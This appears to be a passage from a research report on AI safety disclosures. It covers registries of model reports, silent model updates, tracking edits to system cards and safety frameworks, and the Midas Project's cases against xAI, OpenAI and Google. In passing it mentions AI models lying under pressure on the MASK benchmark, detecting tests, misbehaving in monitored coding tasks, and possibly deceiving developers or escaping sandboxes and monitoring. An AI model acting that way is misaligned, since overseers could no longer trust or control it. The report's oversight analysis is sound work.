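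Frontier developers write much more, but they still control most of what is published. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists several arrangements between companies and outside testers. Some testers may publish without approval after release if they test the public version on their own. Others worked under a confidentiality agreement before launch, so the company must review their findings first. In a third arrangement, the company writes its own summary and the tester checks the facts. For system cards, OpenAI and the tester agree on excerpts or write them together, and OpenAI has the final say.

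Companies have legitimate reasons to review such material, since a tester's full report might contain a working jailbreak or a trade secret. Review also doesn't mean that a company removed anything important. METR, for example, published its full report under the arrangement that allows redaction. But a field marked "external testing: yes" covers all of these cases, including some in which the company could have blocked an unwelcome finding. A second field could record who had final approval of the text.

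### What compilers leave out of a registry

The people who run a registry also affect what is missing when they choose its sources. Reuel and colleagues state that the Evaluation Cards corpus overrepresents English-language benchmarks and frontier-scale models because its sources do. With more than 100,000 results, the corpus can look comprehensive to someone who doesn't know where they came from. A school in Indonesia that wants a small model with good Indonesian would find the corpus much less useful than a company comparing GPT with Claude on English questions would.

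The mix of sources also varies by subject. Only 0.8% of the reporting on safety benchmarks comes from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% for agentic benchmarks, which test whether a model can carry out multi-step tasks. This could be good news, since it means outsiders supply most of the safety scores. It may also mean that few of the safety results in developers' system cards reach the corpus.

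Small hand-made collections have the same problem more obviously. At the end of November 2026, Free Systems had cards from nine developers, and only two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were among the nine Chinese companies that SemiAnalysis counted. Alibaba had no card, although Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models that Chae and colleagues examined. The set is therefore a poor guide to what developers in general disclose, though the selection may be sensible for trading cards about the frontier.

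### An invented example with 40 releases

The effects are easier to see with numbers. The ones in this example are invented.

Suppose developers release 40 models in a year and publish reports for 28 of them. Of those reports, 21 describe a test for biological misuse. In a registry of reports, 75% of the records will describe such a test, and a journalist may write that three quarters of new models go through biological testing.

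The registry doesn't support that claim. Of the 40 releases, 21 (52.5%) have a published test. Developers might have tested any of the other 19 without saying so. If the 21 published tests took place, the share of releases tested is therefore between 52.5% and 100%. The registry's 75% is within this range, but nothing in the data makes it more likely than 60% or 90%.

The figure also depends on the other two kinds of selection. Suppose a compiler includes only the 20 reports from large developers, 18 of which describe a biological test, and those developers also use 10 other models internally that have no reports.

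| Counted models | With a published biological test | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the compiler chose | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| All published reports | 21 of 28 | 75% |
| All public releases | 21 of 40 | 52.5% |
| Public releases and internal models | 21 of 50 | 42% |

All four shares correctly describe the same year. A registry can calculate the first two from its own records, but it needs a list of releases for the third. Only the developers know enough to calculate the fourth.

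Selection can even reverse a trend. Suppose that there are 40 releases again the next year, and developers publish 36 reports, 24 of which describe a biological test. The share of releases with a published test rises from 52.5% to 60%. But in a registry of all the reports, the share that describe a test falls from 75% to 67%, because most of the additional reports don't describe one and come from developers that had previously published nothing.

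### The penalty on candour

A developer that looks for problems and publishes them gives critics something to quote. For example, OpenAI reported that its monitoring flagged 34 coding tasks for serious misbehaviour by Astra. A registry that listed such incidents by company would show 34 for OpenAI from this exercise and none for a developer that ran no such exercise or kept the results private.

Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to disclose internal governance could make companies less willing to examine their own practices closely, because they might have to publish what they find. If that happens, a disclosure rule could leave everyone knowing less, including the developer's own staff.

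But publishing no safety results can also hurt a company. LeiTech argues that ordinary users tend to assume the worst, much as phone buyers do when a manufacturer refuses to run a standard speed test. Users can only react this way if they notice that the results are missing. Buyers notice when a phone is missing from a table of speed tests because they generally know which phones are on sale, but far fewer people could name the models released last month without a system card.

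Registries can make the penalty smaller or larger. A raw count of failures makes it larger. Adding the number of tests, as in "34 in 54,218 tasks", at least shows that the developer looked for failures. A company with no published tests should appear in the same table as "not reported", never as zero. Compilers can also show what is missing from a record without grading it. Reuel and colleagues do this, and assign no letter grades, pass marks or completeness rankings.

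Confidential review is another option. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies might be more willing to open up if an outside reviewer agreed to keep its findings private. This would probably help to fix problems, but it would add very little to a public registry, which could record only that a review took place. Confidentiality seems reasonable for details of how a company monitors its internal models, because publishing them could help an attacker, but it is harder to justify for the results of ordinary tests on a public product.

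### Listing what is missing

The most useful addition to a registry would be a row for every release that has no report. Compilers would have to start from a list of releases, as SemiAnalysis did, and then look for documents. The two public model catalogues that Evaluation Cards draws on already contain much of the material for such a list. Someone could compare these catalogues with an archive of reports and produce a first list of gaps in an afternoon, but would still have to remove duplicates and check whether any models share a report.

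Each row needs the release date and the date of the first report. With both dates, a reader could see that Grok 4 was available for six weeks before its card was published. If there is no report, the row should give the date of the last search, so that nobody mistakes an old result for a current one.

Compilers also need to publish their rules for inclusion. The rules should define a release and specify whether a smaller version of a model counts separately, which developers and languages the registry covers, and how capable or popular a model has to be to be included. Reasonable people will disagree about all of these, and the choices can change the results. SemiAnalysis, for example, would have got a higher percentage by counting model families. If the rules are published, readers can take them into account and other researchers can recalculate the figure using different ones.

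Any percentage should come with its denominator, as in "21 of 28 reports" or "21 of 40 releases". Separate figures for open-weight and closed models, and for developers in different countries, would also help, since an overall average can hide a group with hardly any reports.

None of this would reveal the models that stay inside companies. A registry could still have a row for each major developer that records whether the company publishes a regular report on internal use. That would show which companies disclose nothing on the subject, even if nobody can say how many models they have.

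### Registering a test before its results exist

Medical researchers had a similar problem. A drug company could run several trials and publish only the best one, or measure ten outcomes in a single trial and write about the two that improved. Readers of the published papers could not find the rest. Clinical trial registries deal with this by recording a study before its results exist and keeping the entry even if the researchers publish nothing. The researchers enter the treatment, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment.

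Registration of clinical trials became common after the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later.

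The likely explanation is that registration took away some of researchers' freedom to measure many things and then emphasise whichever had improved. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, and some of those might have been reported as successes before 2000.

This evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that registration caused the change. Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods, and other things changed between them. For instance, ordinary treatment for heart disease improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an additional benefit. They found that neither industry sponsorship nor greater use of active comparison treatments explained the fall. But 55 trials from one funder in one branch of medicine are a small sample, and the effect could be weaker elsewhere.

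AI developers can similarly run a safety test with several prompts and settings, or try a dozen benchmarks, and then choose which results to report in the system card. Reuel and colleagues included a field in Evaluation Cards for a link to a test's preregistration, but it was empty for every benchmark in the corpus.

Each entry in an equivalent registry for model tests would need to identify the exact version of the model, which may not have a public name yet. It would also need to specify the test and its version, the tools and computing power the model may use, the number of attempts, and the score that would change the developer's decision. Reed and colleagues found that all three reports they scored omitted this last item.

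Secrecy is a manageable problem. A developer could file a sealed entry with an independent body, which would publish it when the model comes out or after a fixed period. Without the fixed period, a developer could hide a bad result by cancelling the release and keeping the model for internal use.

Timing is harder. A clinical trial takes years and involves hospitals, patients and ethics committees, so it is hard to run one in secret and register it afterwards. A developer can run a benchmark privately in a few hours, see the score, and then register the test as if it hadn't been run yet. Developers also test their models repeatedly during training, often for good reasons, and registering every run would make little sense. The registry could cover only the final tests before a release decision, but by then developers would often have a good idea of the results.

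Outside testers could solve part of this. An organisation with its own private questions, such as SecureBio, controls when a developer first sees a score on them, so it could refuse to run the test until the developer registers the plan. Medical journals had similar leverage because researchers needed them to publish. But AI developers can publish on their own websites, so a tester that insisted on registration might lose the work to one that didn't, unless a regulator or several large customers also required it.

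## Can a registry show that a report, or the model it describes, has changed?

A registry entry describes a model and its report at one moment, but the developer may change either at any time. It can update the model without updating the report, edit the report, or rewrite the safety framework the report relies on. A registry that keeps dated copies can detect edits to documents. Changes to the model are much harder to detect because the developer runs it on its own servers and outsiders see only its answers.

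### When the model changes but the report doesn't

OpenAI acknowledges that its models change after launch. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the scores for older models come from the "latest versions of those models" and may differ slightly from those published at launch. In a preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI writes that it is "continually iterating" on its models. A registry that copied the launch scores may therefore describe a slightly different model from the one customers now use.

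A new score doesn't prove that the model changed, because OpenAI also changes its tests. For the GPT-5.5 card, it updated its version of HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and recalculated the older models' results.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls a change silent if it materially affects how a system behaves for its users and the developer doesn't publicly disclose it. A developer could make such a change without altering the model's weights, for example by rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation), tightening a safety filter or sending some questions to a cheaper model.

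Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers that let other companies' software use their models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also covered seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock, that run models for customers. They gathered evidence around May 2026 and used archived pages from up to a year earlier where current ones were not enough. One of them scored every company and the other checked the evidence behind the scores.

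They did not count silent updates. They asked whether an outsider could notice one, using 29 questions worth up to 37 points. The nine developers averaged 16.4 points, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The individual answers are more useful than the totals:

| What the developer provides | Developers (out of 9) |
|---|---|
| Version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
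| A documented way to stay on one fixed version | 5 |
| A list of which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to match the model they are using to its safety report | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers can choose dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which of these it tested. Anthropic came closest to identifying exactly what it tested, stating in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released version. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Even when a report gives an exact name, nobody outside the developer can confirm that the model offered under that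 name is the one in the report.

General names are even less reliable. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over 19 months. It listed these releases publicly, so they weren't silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. The paper has no estimate of how often developers change a model without telling anyone.

A model's behavior and availability can also vary by host. Microsoft's Azure by default runs OpenAI's models with content filters that OpenAI's own API does not apply. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, so a registry that gave a single retirement date would be wrong for one group of customers.

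Regulators often require developers to disclose a "material change" without defining one. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

- **Capability:** if an update moves test scores or refusals past a set threshold, or adds a dangerous ability, the developer repeats the full evaluation.
- **Drift:** if the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift past a threshold, the developer updates its documentation.
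- **Components:** if the developer changes a part such as the system prompt or a safety filter, it logs the change within a fixed period.

They offer their thresholds only as illustrations and warn that developers might keep behaviour steady on the test prompts while it drifts on other prompts. Changing the test prompts regularly or keeping some private would help. They also want legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, because six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so.

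The component trigger would help registries most, because it would produce dated entries that they could copy. Developers may object that they sometimes have to adjust a filter quickly to stop a new attack, and that publishing the details would help attackers. A log could give only the date of the change and the type of component.

### Tracking edits to a report

Edits to a report are easier to catch than changes to the model it describes. A tracker saves a dated copy of the report and computes a digital fingerprint of it. If the fingerprint differs from the previous version's, the tracker compares the two texts. A person or a language model then judges whether the difference matters.

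The fingerprint usually comes from a formula called SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and adding a single comma gives a completely different one. A fingerprint can therefore show that a file has changed, but not what changed or by how much.

ConductAtlas is a subscription service that follows these steps for terms of service, privacy policies and similar documents from more than 340 platforms. According to its *How the archive is captured and verified*, it checks every document daily and compares the text to screen out changes unrelated to policy, such as automatically generated page elements. It uses Anthropic's Claude models to help rate how serious each clause is, and acknowledges that this produces some errors.

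### What ConductAtlas recorded for GPT-5.5

ConductAtlas started tracking what it calls the "OpenAI GPT-5.5 System Card" on 6 July 2026. ConductAtlas' *Version history* (2026) lists 11 changes by 20 August. Ten involved links to other OpenAI articles, and one changed only the title's formatting. By the end of September, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 System Card* counted 22 "important changes". The 18 with descriptions all concern links, headers or formatting. For each of the other four, ConductAtlas records only that one sentence changed.

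The likely explanation is that ConductAtlas is tracking the wrong page. The text it stores is nine or ten sentences long and includes the words "Read the System Card", which would make no sense inside the card. The rest matches OpenAI's landing page for the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, which has about 1,500 characters. The card has about 88,000 characters and is at a different address, on OpenAI's Deployment safety site. The landing page ends with a "Keep reading" list, so each new article listed there looks like an edit to the card.

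The false alarms can mislead readers about a company's conduct. On 4 September, ConductAtlas (2026) wrongly reported that OpenAI had removed a link to its article on the Hugging Face break-in, and described the effect as "removing references to specific prior security incidents". A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI was trying to hide a breach. In ConductAtlas's own comparison, the link is still in the new version. It had only moved from second to third place on the reading list because OpenAI had published something about GPT-6 Astra.

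Missed edits are the more serious problem. If OpenAI changed a safety result in the card without changing the landing page, ConductAtlas would record nothing. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a subscriber who sees 22 entries might reasonably believe that ConductAtlas is tracking the card. ConductAtlas could fix both problems by tracking the linked document and ignoring the reading list.

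A registry that tracks the right document can still flag mostly trivial changes. For Claude Sonnet 5, ConductAtlas tracks the system card itself, a PDF. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) reports that 251 sentences changed on 14 July 2026, mostly in spacing, punctuation and page breaks. The main addition was a change log with an entry for 10 July explaining how outsiders can reproduce a result on BrowseComp, a test of web research.

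ConductAtlas (2026) reports 251 modified sentences between the two PDFs, but many of them may be unchanged. Software that extracts text from a PDF often adds stray spaces and line breaks, so a small shift in layout can make untouched sentences look new. Readers can't easily check the count, because ConductAtlas also says it cannot compare the text of the two PDFs. It doesn't explain how it counted the modified sentences without doing so.

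### Change logs and addenda

Trackers would have much less to do if developers documented their own edits well, as Anthropic did in one entry in its card for Claude Opus 4.8. In that entry, for 3 June 2026, Anthropic states that it replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in section 8.11.3. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word, and a model may score higher if it can use more of them. Because the entry gives the date, the section and both wordings, a compiler can quickly correct a record.

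Anthropic has also used a change log to admit a more awkward mistake. It originally reported in its card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, but later disclosed that it had trained on the public test set too. The published scores came from a separate, semi-private set that it had not trained on. Anyone judging those scores would still want to know about the training on the public test set, and might not have found out without the log.

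Old versions need to stay available as well. Anthropic has put successive versions of its Opus 4.6 card at different web addresses. The first version opens without a change log, and a later one has a log that ends on 10 February 2026. Readers can compare the versions to check whether the log matches the edits.

OpenAI's note on its GPT-5.5 card is less helpful because it doesn't identify the passages that changed, only that the company added information about API safeguards on 24 April 2026, the day after publication. ConductAtlas' *Post-Publication API Safeguard Update* advises anyone who read the earlier version to look at the new one, but ConductAtlas can't show what changed because it started tracking more than two months later. A reader who saved OpenAI's PDF of 23 April could find the changes by comparing it with the updated version.

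Developers can also leave the original report unchanged and publish an addendum. OpenAI lists an "Addendum to GPT-6 Luna System Card: October 29, 2026 Update" on its website. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* is an addendum to the May 2025 card for Claude 4. People who cited the original can still find the text they cited. But someone who finds only the original may not realise there is an addendum, so a registry should link each to the other.

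A registry should also keep both versions when a developer replaces a report entirely. OpenAI promised in its preview card for GPT-5.6 to publish an updated version at general release, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July. The preview card is still useful because it shows what OpenAI disclosed before the wider release.

### When the developer rewrites its safety framework

A developer writes its own change log and can leave changes out. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often this happens with safety frameworks. Zhu collected the public versions, dated September 2023 to July 2026, from the twelve developers that had published a framework, along with their change logs and announcements. Seven developers had published at least two versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

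For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added it, or moved it to another document. A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose or what would follow from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" counts as material, as does dropping an item from a list that begins with "including". Dropping an item from a list that begins with "for example" does not.

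Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn about each change:

| Change | What the developer wrote about it | Zhu's label |
|---|---|---|
| Meta went from not releasing high-risk models to releasing them with mitigations | Its change log gives the old and new rules | Announced |
| Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve | It was "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
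| OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access, leaving an optional clause on third-party evaluation | Nothing | Silent |

Developers published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which the developers announced 36%, partly announced 34% and did not announce 30%. The other four pairs, all from xAI, contained another 88 material changes, and xAI published no account of them.

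Zhu's headline figure of 64% silent changes includes those that were partly announced. It is a fair measure of how much a reader would miss by relying on the developer's account, though calling Microsoft's change silent seems harsh. The figures also depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments lowers the 64% to 49% and the 30% to 20%.

Some of the judgments are debatable. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", then replaced the end of the phrase with "from historical rates". Its announcement described the definitions as "sharpened", but Zhu treats the change as a weakening because the number was removed. The new wording is vaguer, but the "2x" was only an example, and the new threshold could be higher or lower depending on which years count as historical.

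Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. If the 173 new commitments were included and all counted as strengthening, that share would fall to just under half. The headline measure counted 70% of weakenings as silent, against 52% of strengthenings. When only completely unmentioned changes count, the figures are 33% and 30%. Developers seem to be vaguer about changes that loosen commitments, but not much more likely to leave those changes unmentioned.

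A long explanation of a revision doesn't necessarily make the changes clear. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the policy's largest revision, ran to more than 14,000 words but clearly announced only 28 of 86 material changes. Anthropic has also published redlines (marked-up copies showing every edit) for five other revisions. Zhu traced one of these redlines and found that it showed all five material changes, two of which were unclear or unmentioned in the written accounts published with it.

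### How far to trust the coding

A system based on Claude did the first coding under Zhu's written rules. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Claude then coded everything three more times, which produced disagreements on 249 rows. Zhu re-examined those rows, had new instances of Claude code them without seeing the earlier answers, and settled the remaining differences. Two other Claude models also coded a sample of 50.

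Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement. The two other models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material, at 0.94 and 1.00. They agreed less on whether the developer had announced it, at about 0.60, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Re-examining the disputed rows cut the share of completely silent changes from 53% to 30%, but lowered the headline figure only from 67% to 64%, so the headline figure is much more reliable than the 30%.

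No other person coded the documents independently. All the models came from Anthropic, one of the developers in the study, and they may misread the documents in the same ways. Zhu published the documents and coding sheets, so other researchers can test the results with human coders.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment. California already requires large developers to justify a material modification within 30 days, and the EU's code of practice calls for a change log explaining how and why the framework changed. A developer can satisfy either with a general explanation. A redline would be an easy improvement, but readers would still have to work out which edits matter. In the redlined revision that Zhu traced, neither the redline nor the written accounts showed whether two of the five changes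 made the policy stricter or looser.

### What an archived copy can prove

An archive with dated copies can show what text was on a page on a particular day, even if the developer kept the same version number. Zhu found nine framework files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta made two material changes to version 1.1 of its framework. It narrowed the scope from models that match or exceed the best available to models that exceed them, and it changed the wording of the test for withholding a release. A registry that listed only "Meta, version 1.1" would not show either change.

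An archive has to save a document before the developer takes it down. Anthropic lists four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its scaling policy, and summarizes what changed in each. But it has withdrawn the first three from the website that hosted them, and Zhu could not retrieve them. Readers know that Anthropic revised its risk tiers in March 2026, for example, but can't compare the old tiers with the new ones.

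The strength of the proof also depends on who holds the copies, because whoever controls an archive could replace a file and its fingerprint together. ConductAtlas promises never to delete or alter a record and cites its fingerprints as protection against tampering. A second copy held elsewhere, such as in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, is much stronger evidence, and ConductAtlas references such a copy where it can.

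Two archived copies of a page show that it changed between two dates, but not why or necessarily on which day. A commitment may disappear because the developer no longer wants to keep it, because it is out of date, or because it has moved to another document. An archive that also holds the other document can help show that the commitment moved, but someone has to ask the developer about the other two reasons.

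An archived system card can't prove which version of a model people received. Researchers can send the same prompts to a model every week and compare the answers, but they can't tell whether a difference comes from new weights, a new filter or a new system prompt. Replicate, one of the hosts that Abraham and Bucknall studied, gives each deployment a fingerprint computed from its contents, which a tester can record and later use to confirm that the deployment hasn't changed. OpenAI or Anthropic could print a similar fingerprint in a system card and return it with every answer, but customers would still have to trust the company because they can't download the model to compute the fingerprint themselves.

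## How are published reports used to hold developers to their commitments?

With dated copies of a developer's documents, a reader can check whether a statement in a model report satisfies an earlier commitment in the developer's safety framework. This takes patience but doesn't require access to the model, so campaigners, journalists and members of parliament can all do it.

The reader works out what triggers the commitment, what the developer then has to do, by when, and with what exceptions, using the version of the framework that applied on the day of the release. The report may show whether the developer did this, but often it doesn't contain enough information to tell.

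Some commitments leave little to check. If a developer writes only that it "may" take a step, no report can show that it broke its word. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) separated the actions that OpenAI's framework requires from those it only encourages or allows, and found that it guarantees no protection.

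### The Midas Project

The best-known group doing this work is the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns for AI companies to govern themselves more strictly. *Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024) described its method as public advocacy. Its first campaign targeted Cognition, a start-up that makes coding agents, for disclosing almost nothing about how it would assess their risks.

The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker followed the promises that companies made at the May 2024 summit, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarises. The companies had until the next summit, in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks, and the group then rated what each had produced. According to a press release reprinted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the results were disappointing overall,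 but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had addressed serious risks such as biological weapons.

A second tracker, The Midas Project's Watchtower, records changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Three of its cases are useful tests of the method because the quality of their evidence varies widely. The Midas Project wants stricter rules and chooses its cases accordingly, so its findings are best read as accusations and checked against the original documents.

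### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

Numerical commitments are the easiest to check. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework and promised an updated version within three months, but took six. In the 20 August version, xAI (2025) required a model's dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark to be below 50% before deployment.

MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

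Six days after xAI published the framework, its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI had run the test on the final version of the model, so the figure applied to the product it released.

xAI didn't mention the limit in the card. It wrote that the result was not a serious concern because it expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. It also judged the model less capable than Grok 4 of helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and the overall risk low. But elsewhere in the same card, xAI acknowledged that people could use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model, and gave this as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4.

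*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from AI Lab Watch, correctly points out that the limit had no exception for a model's purpose or abilities. This is therefore a plain breach of the commitment as written.

The post criticises the limit itself even more harshly. MASK tests whether a model lies when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it would pursue goals of its own. A model may also detect that it is being tested. It can stay under the limit without being honest, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, for example, lied on 63% of questions and was honest on only 14%. The 71.9% result therefore shows that xAI broke its commitment, but is weak evidence about how dangerous the model was.

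The framework's second numerical condition was that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In the card, xAI reported that Grok Code Fast 1 answered none of the harmful requests in a more general test, but gave no result for the set of questions named in the framework. A careful registry editor would enter "not reported" for this condition, even though the general result is encouraging.

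xAI had not replied to the criticism when AI Lab Watch republished the post about a week later. Its next models were close to the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page, gives that model a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning switched on and 63% without, and xAI's framework didn't specify which setting counted. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account of the Watchtower cases from the Midas Project's side, gives 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. She calls this an honesty rate, but she must mean dishonesty, since she describes it as just below the limit.

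xAI (2025) kept its numerical limit on MASK results in a new framework dated 30 December 2025. The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 has no numerical limits (xAI, 2026). xAI now commits to releasing a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". It still runs MASK, and the change log in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists a corrected result, but readers no longer have a limit to compare the result with.

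### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

The second dispute is about wording. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had treated as "High" in cybersecurity at launch. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for safeguards against people misusing the model and against misalignment, meaning that the model itself might deceive its developers, sabotage their research or escape their control.

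OpenAI did introduce safeguards against misuse, but The Midas Project's complaint was about misalignment. OpenAI monitored conversations and tracked suspicious accounts. According to Fortune (2026), it also withheld full API access and reserved the most sensitive uses for vetted security professionals.

For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column in the framework's table of requirements requires protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", which means wide use by OpenAI's own staff. It sets no further condition. The neighbouring column, which explains the risk, describes a model that also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Such a model might get round the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI relies on.

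OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it couldn't block a harmful action as it happened, and OpenAI accepted that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report described in its framework. But the company argued that it didn't need to meet that standard yet. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It promised to make this clearer in future versions.

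That shifted the argument to whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no robust test for this and had used substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't rule the ability out, especially since an earlier, less advanced model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

Another passage in the card gives some support to that objection. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and observed it making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens. This does not meet the framework's definition, which requires the model to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without direction, but it makes a conclusion based on substitute tests look less secure.

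Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports both sides' replies. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law and that its internal experts had confirmed the results on autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who also read the documents closely, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher.

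The Midas Project has the better case on the text, because the required safeguards don't mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading fits the reason it gave for the requirement and may well be what it intended. But OpenAI published that reading on the day of the release, in the report on the model whose compliance depended on it. If it had amended the framework a month earlier, critics could have called the change a weakening, but the system card would have matched the rules.

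Nolan also asked the California Attorney General's office about the case. The office said on or before 10 February 2026 that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the missing report

In the third case, the disputed report may never have existed. Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini models for difficult problems. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher says Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

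The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations of the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done further safety evaluations and that the results supported the launch. On 19 February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that people had therefore used it for seven days while Google pointed to a report on its predecessor.

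The inference is plausible, but the public record doesn't prove it. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline than the ordinary model, because a mode that spends longer on each problem should score higher than the ordinary model.

As Gallagher quotes it, the commitment depends on performance, so a large enough improvement would trigger it even if Google had kept the same model. Whether the model was new therefore matters less than the argument suggests. Google may have met the commitment, since it says it ran further evaluations. But outsiders had no published results to check, and promising to evaluate a model doesn't necessarily mean promising to publish the findings.

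Google had faced a similar complaint in 2025 over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it made available to the public about three weeks before publishing the model card. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google said it was meeting the commitments. The signatories could attract attention and ask for an explanation, but they wrote as individuals about a voluntary promise, so Google had no legal duty to change anything.

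### When a discrepancy has legal consequences

xAI's breach was the clearest of the three, but it came four months before California's law on frontier AI took effect. By February 2026 the law applied, but OpenAI disputed the meaning of its commitment, and Google had not published the evaluations that might have settled the matter. A regulator would have had a much easier case if xAI had released another model above its limit in early 2026. The limit was still in the framework that xAI had written to comply with the new law, and xAI would probably have reported the score itself.

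California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Nolan notes that the law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. This could matter in cases like GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that it was "activating the associated safeguards" and explained only much later that it believed some did not apply.

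New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the code of practice gives them a detailed way to comply. METR (2025) based a sample framework on the code, with headings for the contents of a model report, updates to the report, independent external assessors and serious incidents.

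| | Published | Sent to officials | Enforcement and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious safety incidents | Attorney General; $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
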